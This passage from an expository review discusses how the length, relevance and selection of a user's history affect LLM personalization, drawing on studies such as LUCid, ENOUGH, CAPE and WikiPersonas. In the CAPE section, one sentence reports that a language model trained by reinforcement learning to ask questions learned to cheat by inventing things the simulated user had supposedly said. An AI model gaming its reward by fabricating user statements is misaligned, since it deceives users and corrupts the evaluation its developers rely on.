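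The trade results are good evidence that the method can keep accuracy from rising as the record gets longer. The wallets and the task were the same, and only the form in which the model received the history differed. A researcher who had tried only the examples from similar wallets would have concluded that a longer record doesn't help.

It is less clear that accuracy rose because the model learned about the person. Predictions of trades were also more accurate for wallets that made more transactions per market, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the local signal in repeated activity. If someone has been selling a position in small amounts all morning, the next transaction will probably be another sale, whatever the person's character. Beliefs are closer than trades to what an assistant would need to know about a user, and a modest record was enough to predict them.

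Belief accuracy was generally lower for wallets that had bet on more markets, across groups ranging from 21 to 49 markets up to 200 to 500. The groups contain different people, so this doesn't show that lengthening one person's record lowers accuracy. Someone who bets on hundreds of markets probably has more varied opinions, or more varied reasons for betting, than someone who bets only on American politics.

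### When the system's memory is the limit

Adding items to a prompt eventually causes problems of its own. In *PROTTT*, Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a system that stores what it has learned about a user in a small add-on to the language model. The system reads the person's record in chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each chunk, it adjusts the add-on to make the model better at predicting that person's text. When new items arrive, it updates the existing add-on without rereading the old items.

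Ordinary training of this kind mostly teaches a model to imitate someone's wording. Park, Bhang and colleagues therefore prepared the add-on in advance, using written profiles of other people, so that it would also learn facts and preferences from a record. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny language model by current standards.

One test used ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and reward replies that change their mind. The model had to predict which replies would succeed. Another test used LaMP's product ratings. The records were real posts, comments and reviews, and these results used up to the latest 100 items of each.

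| Method | ChangeMyView (AUC, higher is better) | Product ratings (average error in stars, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, no record | 0.466 | 2.10 |
| Record in the prompt | 0.475 | 0.89 |
| ProTTT before reading the record | 0.518 | 1.35 |
| ProTTT after reading the record | 0.624 | 0.77 |

Having a personal record clearly helped ProTTT, but a longer record did not clearly help more. Park, Bhang and colleagues varied the number of recent items from 10 to 300 among people who had at least 300. They describe ProTTT's performance as stable and claim only that it didn't get worse. When the record was in the prompt, performance on ChangeMyView fell between 30 and 100 items, and longer records didn't fit in the model's context window. The study is therefore evidence that a good method can keep a long record from doing harm, which is a much weaker claim than that accuracy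 keeps rising.

The curve may be flat because the latest ten items already contained most of what mattered, or because the add-on forgets older information as it takes in new information. Such forgetting could flatten the curve even if every item were useful. To test for it, Park, Bhang and colleagues joined dialogues from eight people into one artificial record and had the system read them in order. As it took in the later dialogues, the model gave lower probabilities to true statements about the first person, although it forgot less than a model with everything in the prompt. The ChangeMyView test also involved only 12 people and 74 questions, too few to reveal a slow rise.

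Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, built TAP-PER, a system that uses a person's whole record for every question. It runs on Llama 3.1 8B and learns roughly 32,000 numbers for each user to represent their lasting preferences. For each new question, it also computes a weighted average of all the items in the record, giving more weight to relevant and recent ones. The model receives the result as a few extra inputs instead of the record's text.

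To find out whether the whole record was necessary, Cao and colleagues used a keyword search to select only 10, 20, 30 or 50 items for the weighted average. They tested this on two LaMP tasks, choosing tags for movies and writing titles for scholarly papers, with about 100 of the most active users in each. The full record gave the best results on both tasks, and raising the limit from 10 to 50 items did not eliminate the difference.

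For the papers, the full record's advantage fits the idea that retrieval discards useful information, since the average author had 443 papers. But the average movie record had only 56 items, so a limit of 50 would have included most of a typical record. The number of items therefore can't explain much of the full record's advantage for movies, unless a few people had far longer records than the rest. In both tasks, the search could choose from the entire record, so limiting retrieval to 10 items is not the same as having a record of only 10.

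Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a truncated-record test. They trained the system on half of the users, then showed it limited amounts of history from the other half without fitting any parameters to them. For movie tags, accuracy stayed between 62.6% and 62.9% however much history was visible, compared with 60.7% for a population model. For paper titles, the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap in wording, rose from 0.504 with the least history to 0.540 with more. The population model scored 0.480, so the shortest record provided about 40% of the eventual gain.

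The contrast makes sense if long records mainly reveal quirks, since a choice among 15 movie tags leaves little room for individuality, while authors can word a title in many ways. But the evidence for the rise is weak. The full test set for titles had 107 questions from 101 authors, so half of the authors would supply only about 50 titles, and ROUGE-L can vary a lot from one title to the next.

Cao and colleagues also trained the system on the older half of each record and then fed it the newer half in five portions. Updating only the user's own numbers steadily improved the titles, which suggests that even a couple of hundred papers had not supplied everything useful about an author. Movie tags improved less, with only a few items in each portion. But the added items were also the most recent, and people's interests change, so the gains may have come as much from newer information as from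 a longer record.

### A power law from a recommender system

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see online, offer much more data. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) report a learning curve in *PRISM* from a recommendation service at Meta with about a billion users. Their system is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings. Each item in a user's record is an encounter with something such as a video, stored as 128 numbers that describe how the video related to that user at that moment. The same cooking video can therefore be described differently for a food creator and a casual viewer.

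The aim was to predict whether users would like, comment on, share or dislike what they saw. Wu and colleagues measured success by normalized entropy, which divides the error in a model's predicted probabilities by the error from always predicting the average rate. They then fitted the improvement with a power law, in which n is the number of events:

gain = 0.0131 · n^0.468

Doubling the history multiplies the gain by 2^0.468, or about 1.38, no matter how long the history already is. Such a curve has no ceiling, although on linear axes it rises more and more slowly and can look as if it is leveling off.

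The formula matches all four measurements, but so do others, such as the two-part curve in the last column of the table. That curve uses the same values of κ as the invented example above, 5 for type and 200 for quirks. Its formula is 0.038·n/(n + 5) + 0.243·n/(n + 200), and it can never exceed 0.28%.

| Events in the record | Measured gain | Power law | Two-part curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.06% | 0.060% | 0.060% |
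| 76 | 0.10% | 0.099% | 0.103% |
| 135 | 0.13% | 0.130% | 0.135% |
| 240 | 0.17% | 0.170% | 0.170% |
| 1,000 | not tested | 0.33% | 0.24% |

The two curves are practically indistinguishable between 26 and 240 events. They are far apart at 1,000, but Wu and colleagues stored at most 400 events per user. Their data are good evidence that the gain was still growing at 240 events, but provide little evidence about whether it grows without limit.

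The gains look tiny because Wu and colleagues added the new history to a system that already used many other kinds of information. They regard an improvement of more than 0.03% as statistically significant, so even the smallest value in the table counts as real. But the curve shows how much a longer history adds to such a system, and it might have a different shape for one that had no other information about the person.

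If the same power law did apply to a chatbot, a user with 30 items would get 38% of the gain that a user with 240 items gets, from one-eighth of the record. Doubling the first user's gain would take about 130 items, and doubling it again about 580. The gain would keep growing as the record got longer, but one more item would add about three times as much for the user with 30 items as for the user with 240. A power law therefore partly supports both views, since the first few dozen items are the most valuable and later ones still add to the gain.

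### When payment histories stop helping

In *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data from Alipay, a Chinese payment app, to train a model that turns a person's payment history into a short list of numbers. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use those numbers for tasks in areas such as marketing and risk control. With data from 100 million users, extending the history from 30 to 60 days clearly improved the results, but extending it to 120 days improved them little further.

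Dou and colleagues attribute this to repetition. People pay the same bus fare every morning and the same phone bill every month, so a longer history contains many more payments but not much more information. Doubling the model's size from 0.2 to 0.4 billion parameters reduced the training error but left accuracy on the later tasks almost unchanged, apparently because the extra capacity went into fitting routine details.

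This does not necessarily conflict with the curve from Meta. The median Alipay user generated about six events a day, so 60 days is about 360 events, more than the 240 at which Wu and colleagues stopped. But Alipay events and Meta events are different things, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The Alipay limit also moved when Dou and colleagues compressed the payment history into a fixed number of codes instead of giving the model every payment. They used residual quantization, which matches a piece of history to the closest entry in a list of typical patterns, then uses another list to describe what that match left out, and so on. The early codes capture broad habits, such as regular spending on transport, and the later ones add details, such as a preference for certain shops.

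With short histories, the compressed version had no clear advantage. From about 64 days, it did better than the raw payments, and the gap widened as the histories grew. The flattening at 60 days therefore occurred at least partly because the model failed to find the useful information among the repetition. Dou and colleagues also argue that the smallest sufficient set of codes grows as a power of the amount of data. If that is right, any system with fixed memory per user, such as ProTTT, will eventually run out of space.

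### From clicks to opinions

Data from recommender systems and payment apps are weak evidence about how quickly a chatbot can learn someone's values or opinions. Clicks and payments are easy to predict from earlier ones because people repeat themselves. Someone who watched four cooking videos yesterday will probably watch another today. A user who asks a chatbot about assisted dying may never have raised the subject before, and hundreds of earlier questions about spreadsheets would be of little use in predicting the user's views on it.

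A click is also an ambiguous sign of what someone values. People comment on posts that make them angry and watch videos they would be embarrassed to recommend. A system could predict this behavior perfectly and still be wrong about what the person would endorse on reflection, which is often what matters when a chatbot gives advice.

Opinions could be easier to learn than clicks. If someone's views on taxes, immigration and policing tend to go together, a few answers would be enough to predict many of the others, and accuracy would level off early. If each view formed separately, accuracy would rise slowly for as long as new topics kept coming up. An exponent estimated from video recommendations can't show which is true. Neither can the study by Yang and colleagues, because its "beliefs" are bets on what will happen, and two people with opposite values can make the same bet.

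Researchers have also plotted learning curves for models that were each fitted to one celebrity, using interviews and writings that do express opinions. Whether those curves apply to other people is a separate dispute.

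## The view that the choice of data matters more than its amount

A learning curve counts every item in a record equally, although one item can be more informative than hundreds of others. If a user mentions being in ninth grade, that should affect a chatbot's advice about exercise, films and alcohol. A hundred questions about spreadsheet formulas may reveal nothing as useful. Some researchers therefore consider the length of a record a poor guide to accuracy, because they think thirty items may be plenty or nearly useless, depending on what they contain.

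The one-trait formula extends easily to items of unequal value. Suppose each item has its own κ, the ratio of its noise to the variance between people. The item then adds 1/κ to a running total, S, and the whole record explains this share of the variance:

S / (S + 1)

If all n items have the same κ, S is n/κ and the share of variance explained is n/(n + κ), as before. Three items with a κ of 1 explain 75% of the variance. If κ is 30, it takes 90 items to explain as much, and the first 30 explain only 50%.

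Since 1/κ is never negative, an extra item can't reduce accuracy in this model as long as the system weights each item correctly. A worthless item adds zero. If accuracy falls as a record grows, the system must be giving some items too much weight. Several experiments suggest that language models do this.

### When more history makes responses worse

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied how much personal history a model read in six of LaMP's tasks, which use real people's documents and ratings. For each question, a search program ranked the items in the person's record by relevance, and Qwen3.5-9B received the top few. The full records were usually much longer, with task averages ranging from 16 tweets to 205 news articles. The quality index in the table combines the scores from all six tasks.

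| Items in the prompt | Quality index | Added tokens | Cases worse than with no items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

The first item gave more than half the improvement that five items did. Going from five to ten lowered quality by 0.8 points, though ten items were still better than none. The last column is more worrying for anyone running a chatbot, because with ten items, personal history made the output worse in almost a third of cases. Some of this harm may be trivial, since three of the six tasks score writing by its overlap with the original wording.

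Liu and colleagues then built a system called ENOUGH, which sets how many items to use for each question. A small controller takes as input the question, up to 20 candidate items and the items already picked. It estimates how much each remaining candidate would help, then either adds the best one or stops. To train it, Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of items and measured how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer, with a penalty for length.

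ENOUGH used 510 tokens of history on average, compared with 931 for the search program's top five items, but it was more accurate on movie tags (53.9% versus 49.8%) and had a lower average error on product ratings (0.27 stars versus 0.31). Brevity itself doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty for length, the controller chose about 45% more text and the quality index rose very slightly, from 99.9 to 100.2, so adding more well-chosen items apparently does no harm on average.

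In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper decline using invented users. A good answer to each of their 1,936 questions depends on a fact about the user, such as age group, religion, country or a health condition. The user never states the fact, so the model has to infer it from earlier chats. For instance, a good workout plan depends on the user's age, and the only clue might be a remark about "my grade" in a chat about something else.

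The other chats in the history are distractors, which are about general knowledge and contain no personal information. Okite and colleagues chose distractors that resembled the question and relevant chats that didn't. A language model judged whether each response suited the user, and its verdicts agreed well with human judges'. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-27B, which read only the user's side of each chat.

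| What the model received with the question | Average prompt (tokens) | Suitable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not reported | 46.1% |
| Only the relevant chats | 502 | 74.4% |
| A history of 5 chats | 1,021 | 60.3% |
| A history of 10 chats | 1,972 | 54.2% |
| A history of 30 chats | 5,744 | 50.8% |
| A history of 50 chats | 9,325 | 49.0% |
| A history of 200 chats | 36,530 | 47.5% |
| The fact itself | not reported | 95.4% |

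The relevant chats raised the share of suitable responses by 28.3 percentage points. Adding about 500 tokens of distractors halved that gain, and with 200 chats only 5% of it remained. Stating the relevant fact directly, such as the user's age group, helped far more than providing the 36,530-token history from which the model could have inferred it.

These histories grew longer without adding information about the user, and the distractors were unusually confusing. A real person's chats would probably reveal something new now and then. The experiment therefore shows that the number of items can be a very poor measure of how much is known about a person, but it doesn't show that learning more about a person makes alignment less accurate.

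Two other studies found milder effects. Park (2026), in *MoF*, built a system that summarizes a user's recent items and uses the summary to select which of seven shared scoring modules to apply to candidate responses from GPT-3.5. Predictions of real people's product ratings were most accurate when the summary covered about 128 recent reviews, and headline writing was also best at a moderate length. But 128 reviews is already a long record. LaMP's reviewers have about 185 reviews on average, and raising the limit above 128 changed nothing for those with fewer than 128. Park also tested only 50 users at a time, in three runs, so the peak could partly be due to chance.

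In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of history items they gave Qwen3-8B before it answered questions from LaMP-QA, a benchmark for personalized long answers. Scores rose quickly with the first few items, then leveled off and fluctuated slightly.

Su and colleagues drew up 13 factors that can make a response suit a person, such as whether it fits what the person already knows or respects their practical constraints. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.327 without any history and 0.416 with retrieved history. Adding descriptions of all 13 factors raised the score to 0.433, and including only the factors relevant to each question raised it to 0.442. Adding the history raised the score about ten times as much as choosing among the factors did, although some of the gain from the history came from the search that selected it.

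### Irrelevant, conflicting and outdated items

LUCid isolates the effect of irrelevance, because its distractors neither reveal anything about the user nor contradict the relevant chats. Irrelevant items can do harm by diluting the relevant ones. If a system averages 5 items that show a strong preference with 15 that show nothing, the preference appears only a quarter as strong as it is. MoF is vulnerable to this problem because it averages over the user's history. Language models don't average their prompts this simply, but irrelevant text that resembles the question can also make their answers worse.

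Items can also conflict because people want different things in different situations. A reviewer might give most novels five stars and most kitchen gadgets three. A system that averages all the reviews would predict four stars for both, and more reviews would increase its confidence in those predictions without correcting them. Su and colleagues suggest that such competing preferences may explain the fluctuations in their curve. A good system would learn separate preferences for novels and gadgets, but it would then have fewer reviews for each.

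Finally, an item may have been accurate once but no longer be. Suppose that each item has noise variance σ² and that the person's preference takes a small random step, with variance δ², between one item and the next. If the system estimates the current preference by averaging the latest n items, its expected squared error is

σ²/n + δ²·(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The first term shrinks as noise averages out, while the second grows as the average includes older data. The results below use σ² = 9 and δ² = 0.01.

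| Latest items averaged | Error from noise | Error from outdated items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The error is smallest at about 52 items, and using 200 doubles the error. If preferences changed more slowly, the best number of items would be higher. A system could avoid this increase in error by giving older items less weight.

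This could explain the peak at 128 reviews, and Park suggests that a moderate length limits the influence of older interactions. But Park varied only how many recent reviews the system used, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reviews' age from the effect of their number. A researcher could separate them by giving the system a person's newest 100 reviews, then their oldest 100, and comparing its accuracy on the same new products.

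### Better retrieval and stronger models

One objection is that these results reflect flaws in the particular systems tested. A better search method or a more capable model might find the useful items in a record of any length.

Better retrieval would help on LUCid, since Qwen gave suitable responses 74.4% of the time when it saw only the relevant chats. But those chats are difficult to find because most search programs look for text that is similar in meaning to the question. Okite and colleagues singled out the questions about age, location and religion, where the relevant chat is usually on an unrelated topic. In a history of 200 chats, a standard search put the relevant one in its top five for only 0.7% of these questions, compared with the 2.5% expected from picking five chats at random.

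Using a language model to rank the chats had a similar problem. When Qwen-3.5-27B ranked 30 chats by their importance for a personalized response, the relevant one was in the top ten for 13% of these questions, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Okite and colleagues then told the model to look for information that would change the answer, even if it seemed unrelated to the question. This raised the figure to 35%, so the instructions removed the bias towards similar topics but left the model little better than chance. These results are partly due to the benchmark's design, which pairs unusually dissimilar relevant chats with unusually similar distractors.

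Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a nearly ideal search. After ENOUGH stopped, they made it continue and add as many as three more items. The table shows how often they classed the result as harmful.

| How the extra items were chosen | Harmful with one extra item | Harmful with three |
|---|---|---|
| By the search program | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| By ENOUGH's controller | 16.9% | 35.9% |
| With knowledge of the correct answer | 11.9% | 25.1% |

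Choosing items with knowledge of the correct answer roughly halved the harm, so poor selection accounts for much of it. But even then, harm became more common as items were added. At some point, no remaining item is worth including, and a system that must always use a fixed number of items will do harm however well it ranks them.

Irrelevant chats may interfere less with a more capable model. Okite and colleagues gave four models a history of 50 chats, and the table below shows the results. The last column divides the improvement from the full history by the improvement from the relevant chats alone.

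| Model | Question only | 50 chats | Relevant chats only | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 46.1% | 49.0% | 74.4% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 49.3% | 78.2% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.4% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.7% | 57.2% | 80.4% | 38% |

The full history was slightly better than none for every model, but most of the benefit disappeared, even though 50 chats came to only about 9,000 tokens, which any of these models can easily read. Gemini kept much more of the gain than the others, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model and could shrink as models improve. All four models are relatively small, and the developers' largest models might do considerably better. Okite and colleagues also ran Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

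Evidence from larger models is mixed. With GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* didn't prefer responses that drew on nine memory entries, but the study didn't test whether three entries would have been better. By contrast, a model predicted Polymarket trades most accurately when it read a wallet's full history.

The harm from long records therefore looks like a weakness of current systems that better selection and better models could reduce. The unequal value of items is a more lasting problem, because even a perfect model couldn't infer a user's age from a hundred questions about spreadsheets.

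### Asking for the missing information

If the record doesn't contain the right information, the system can ask for it. Suppose 15 preferences matter for a kind of task, and each ordinary conversation reveals one of them at random. Learning all 15 would take about 50 conversations on average, but only 15 direct questions. Real conversations don't cover preferences this evenly, so a user who always asks about similar things might never reveal some of them.

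Even 15 questions are too many for most people. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) present CAPE, which asks only five and infers the remaining preferences. They argue that even users with long records face a cold start whenever a new task depends on preferences that their earlier interactions didn't cover.

CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together from the profiles of other users. Each profile lists a person's preferences on every criterion for a task, such as how much detail to include. A hidden variable, z, represents what kind of user someone is. In one version, z is one of several user types, and preferences are independent of one another within each type.

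When a new user arrives, CAPE begins with the probability of each type in the population. The table gives an invented example with two types.

| Preference | Type A (40% of users) | Type B (60% of users) | Before any question | If the user wants detail | If the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanations | 90% | 20% | 48% | known | known |
| Worked examples | 80% | 30% | 50% | 68% | 34% |
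| Formal tone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose CAPE asks about detail and the user wants it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user is type A rises from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%

The probability that the user also wants worked examples is then

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675

or about 68%, up from 50%. CAPE has changed its prediction about worked examples without asking about them. Its prediction about tone stays the same because both types are equally likely to want a formal one.

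To choose a question, CAPE calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about z. For a question about criterion c, the expected *information gain* is

gain(c) = H(z) − E[H(z | answer to c)]

where H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability, and E is the average over the possible answers. In the example, asking about detail gains 0.38 bits, asking about worked examples gains 0.18 and asking about tone gains nothing. A simpler rule would be to ask about whichever preference is hardest to predict. That rule could waste a question on tone, since it would learn nothing else from the answer.

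After each answer, CAPE updates its probabilities and chooses what to ask next. After the fifth answer, it predicts the user's preference on every criterion and passes the predictions to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

### How well CAPE's questions worked

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users on problems in medicine, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain had 100 problems with 50 users per problem, and the test problems didn't appear in training. CAPE used 15 criteria for each problem, but the average user cared about only two to four. If a user cares about three, five questions chosen at random will uncover one of them on average and miss all three 26% of the time.

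The main comparison was with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. CAPE's responses were 80.8% aligned with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for the language model, and CAPE needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer interactions. When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE changed its next question 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the language model. CAPE had about 12,000 parameters, compared with the language model's 8 billion.

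The difference probably comes from how the systems learn. The model trained by reinforcement learning gets a single score at the end of a conversation and has to work out which questions led to it. CAPE learns from complete profiles, which show every preference directly. When Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more forthcoming, the trained model learned to cheat by inventing things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with it.

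Bose and colleagues report that most of CAPE's improvement came from knowing how preferences go together, and that adapting the questions to the user's answers saved only about one question per interaction. CAPE's success is therefore weaker support for choosing data carefully than it first appears. It fits equally well with the view that a few examples are enough because a few shared patterns explain most differences between people.

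The comparison was also between two ways of asking questions, so it can't show that five well-chosen questions beat a long record of ordinary use, which the argument for asking depends on. A direct test would ask people with long records CAPE's five questions and compare predictions based on their answers with predictions based on 30, 100 or 300 of their past interactions. If the predictions from past interactions were much more accurate, the case for asking would apply mainly to new users.

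Using CAPE with real people would require asking many of them about every criterion for many kinds of task to build complete profiles. Simulated users can supply such profiles easily. Real answers would be noisier, and the correlations between them might be weaker. If wanting detail barely predicted wanting worked examples, for example, CAPE would need a question about each.

### The cost of asking

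Questions take up the user's time. Five may be acceptable before a chatbot explains a diagnosis, but most people would find that many irritating before it gives them a recipe. CAPE treats each task as a cold start, so users could have to answer questions every time unless the system saved the answers that apply to other tasks.

Asking users questions can also make alignment less accurate. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier test in which frontier models tried to find out what users wanted, and 29% of the attempts produced a response that suited the user less than a generic one.

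The burden is easier to justify when a single answer makes a big difference. Without any history, Qwen's responses in LUCid were suitable for 75% of questions that depended on a health condition, perhaps because it gave cautious advice to everyone. For questions that depended on the user's country, the figure was only 11%. Stating the relevant fact raised both to nearly 100%. Asking for the user's country would help in most cases, while asking about health would usually be unnecessary. However, missing a health condition could do far more damage than recommending the wrong phone company.

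People's answers may also differ from their choices. Someone may ask for rigorous explanations because they would like to be the kind of person who reads them, then consistently choose shorter ones. CAPE's evaluation can't detect this because the same profile determines both how a simulated user answers and how well the final response scores, so what the user says they want is correct by definition. In Shenfeld and colleagues' work, five choices between responses were a better guide to simulated users' preferences than written instructions.

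A system can avoid relying on self-description by showing the user two responses during a normal conversation and learning from the choice. But each comparison has to help the user now as well as provide information about their preferences. A choice between two very different responses reveals more than a choice between two similar ones that both suit the user, but one of the different responses will probably be a poor answer. That risk makes sense in the first few conversations, when the system has little information about the user and many future responses to improve. Later, it should mostly offer responses it already predicts the user will like. Users also have to read two responses instead of one, so even this method works best if the system saves comparisons for cases where its prediction is uncertain and the choice would change what it does next.

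## The view that results on famous people carry over to ordinary users

Researchers can generate any number of preferences for simulated users, but nobody can check those preferences against a real person. Ordinary people can report their own preferences, but few will judge more than a few dozen responses. Records that short, like those in PRISM, aren't enough to train a model for each person, let alone to plot how the model improves as the record grows. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) points out that it remains unclear how well current personalization systems work for real users.

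Using famous people seems to avoid both problems. Their interviews, speeches and books can cover decades, which is enough material for a whole learning curve. Outsiders can also check a dataset's descriptions of them. If Ellen DeGeneres is described as a vegan, anyone can find out that she stopped being one after 2020. A similar mistake about an invented person would go unnoticed because there would be no real person to check it against.

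This view requires only that if one method works better than another for famous people, it also works better for everyone else. A chatbot can still be less accurate for a new user than for a former president. Similarly, a tire maker can compare two kinds of rubber on a race track even though customers never drive that fast.

Suppose method A beats method B by g percentage points on famous people, and fame helps A by d points more than it helps B. A's lead with ordinary users is then g − d, so A stays ahead as long as d is smaller than g. Large leads are therefore more likely to carry over than small ones. A method that relies on recognizing the person's name could lose its whole lead, because the model won't recognize an ordinary user's name.

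### Building preferences for fifty famous people

*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. It covers 11 topics and attributes on which people differ, such as diet, politics and religion. For each one, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) listed up to five categories and a famous person to represent each category. The resulting 50 people were mostly wealthy Americans.

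GPT-4 then wrote 200 questions per person. Half are *personal* questions, which the person might ask an assistant in daily life. The other half are *divergent* questions, which everyone in the same group might ask while hoping for different answers. Halle Berry, for example, represents the ketogenic diet and shares her divergent questions with a vegan and three others. Each kind is split evenly between training and testing, so each person has 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs.

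The responses came from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Asking it the same question repeatedly produced responses with similar content, so the researchers prompted it to generate different kinds of people who might be asking and then answer one of them. From 50 responses to each question, they kept 20 with similar scores from a general reward model, then picked the four that differed most. Because of this filtering, a population model should do little better than chance, and a high score can't come mainly from preferences that most people share.

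Finally, GPT-4 simulated the famous person and compared the four responses in a knockout tournament. The winner became the preferred response in the pair. For Berry's question about healthier versions of well-known cuisines, GPT-4 chose a ketogenic menu over a vegan one and cited her diet.

The 100 training pairs are therefore GPT-4's guesses about a person, and contain nothing the person wrote or chose. Decades of interviews influence the dataset only through what GPT-4 learned from them in training. Tang and colleagues say this clearly and don't claim that their simulated versions are faithful to the real people.

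### How far the labels can be trusted

The researchers themselves rated 100 of the questions on whether the person might really ask them and whether public information could settle which answer the person would prefer. On a scale from 1 (definitely) to 3 (not likely), personal questions averaged 1.18 on both. Divergent questions averaged 1.52 on the first and 1.44 on the second, so the evidence for their labels is weaker.

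To check the labels, nine friends of the researchers predicted the preferences of five of the famous people. For each person, two of them judged the same ten pairs. They first took a two-question quiz about that person, and anyone who failed had to read at least the person's Wikipedia page. Their choices matched GPT-4's 78% of the time, from 95% for Donald Trump to 70% for Joe Biden and DeGeneres. With only 100 judgments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 86%.

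Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce, averaged 0.51 between annotators and GPT-4 and 0.49 between the two annotators. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute for a human annotator as another human. But the annotators, like GPT-4, were guessing what Trump would choose. The agreement shows that their answers and GPT-4's reflect a similar image of Trump, which may not match his actual choices.

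The instructions also encouraged the annotators to rely on that public image. They included the same two worked examples as GPT-4's prompt and told annotators to assume that people like responses that support their known views. They also told annotators not to consider that someone might want to hear the other side in order to argue better, as a real politician preparing for a debate might.

Wrong labels don't necessarily spoil a comparison between methods. If a method predicts a person's true preference with accuracy *a*, and a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracy is

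e + (1 − 2e)·a

With 22% of labels wrong, methods whose true accuracies are 70% and 80% would score 61.2% and 66.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, but the better method still scores higher. This is one of the best arguments that rankings carry over to ordinary users, because it holds even if the measured accuracies are badly off. It fails if the errors follow a pattern that one method can learn. For instance, if GPT-4 labels politicians by stereotype, a method that reproduces the stereotype will be marked correct even where the stereotype is wrong.

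### What the models knew about each person

Tang and colleagues compared several *prefixes*, pieces of text placed before the question to give the model information about the person.

| Prefix | Content | Available for an ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Yes |
| Tag | A meaningless ID | Yes, if the user's data were used in training |
| Examples | Two of the person's questions, each with the preferred response | Yes |
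| Zephyr's description | What Zephyr inferred from four such examples | Yes |
| GPT-4's description | What GPT-4 inferred from four such examples | Yes |
| Name | The person's name | No |
| Named description | What GPT-4 wrote when told the name | No |

The inferred descriptions were often poor. Given four of Sir Ian McKellen's examples, Zephyr described a fictional writer and historian called Sarah Johnson who dresses as a Roman soldier for reenactments. GPT-4 inferred an older person, possibly retired, with an interest in botany and eldercare. Neither description mentioned acting or gay rights, presumably because none of the four examples did. Across all 50 people, GPT-4's descriptions shared only slightly more words with the correct named description than with someone else's.

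For each test pair, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the preferred response than to the other, averaging over tokens so that length didn't decide the result. Guessing would get 50% right.

### Prompting and personal models

The simplest method, putting the prefix in Zephyr's prompt without further training, had little effect when tested on ten people from the politics and diet groups. With two examples in the prompt, Zephyr got 48.7% of personal questions and 49.8% of divergent ones right, which is no better than guessing. Searching the record for the two most relevant examples raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, and adding more examples didn't reliably improve the results. Three other models with one to eight billion parameters also scored between 47% and 50%. The named description helped Zephyr most, but not for the people on whom Zephyr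 had done worst.

The second method was to train a personal model for each of the ten people. The researchers fitted a small add-on to an earlier version of Zephyr so that the model gave that person's preferred responses a higher probability than the rejected ones. The personal models did much better than prompting, especially on divergent questions.

When the researchers tested each personal model on the other nine people, it also improved on their personal questions, so some of what it had learned must apply to people in general, or at least to these ten. It didn't improve at all on the other people's divergent questions. Giving it a named description of the new person didn't help either, since it had learned only one person's preferences.

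### One model for everyone

The third method was to train a single add-on on many people's pairs, with a prefix indicating whose preferences to follow. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the shared model on about 40 people and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until everyone had been in the test group. In a harder version, they left out a whole topic at a time, for example by training without any politicians and then testing on politicians. The table shows the harder version's results for people who were not in the training data.

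| Prefix | Personal questions | Divergent questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 52% |
| Tag | 56% | 53% |
| Two examples | 60% | 60% |
| Zephyr's description | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4's description | 61% | 64% |
| Name | 61% | 64% |
| Named description | 63% | 67% |

The row for GPT-4's description is closest to a new user's situation. The shared model had not been trained on data from the person or anyone chosen for the same topic, and its only information about them came from four examples. It still scored 12 points higher on divergent questions than it did without a prefix. On the same questions, accuracy was at most four points higher for people whose data had been used in training than for new people with the same kind of prefix.

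Some topics may be harder to generalize to than others. For politicians' personal questions, accuracy was 54% when the model had trained without the politics group, compared with 61% for people it had trained on. Only two of 22 such comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. But with only four or five people in most groups, the test could easily miss a real drop.

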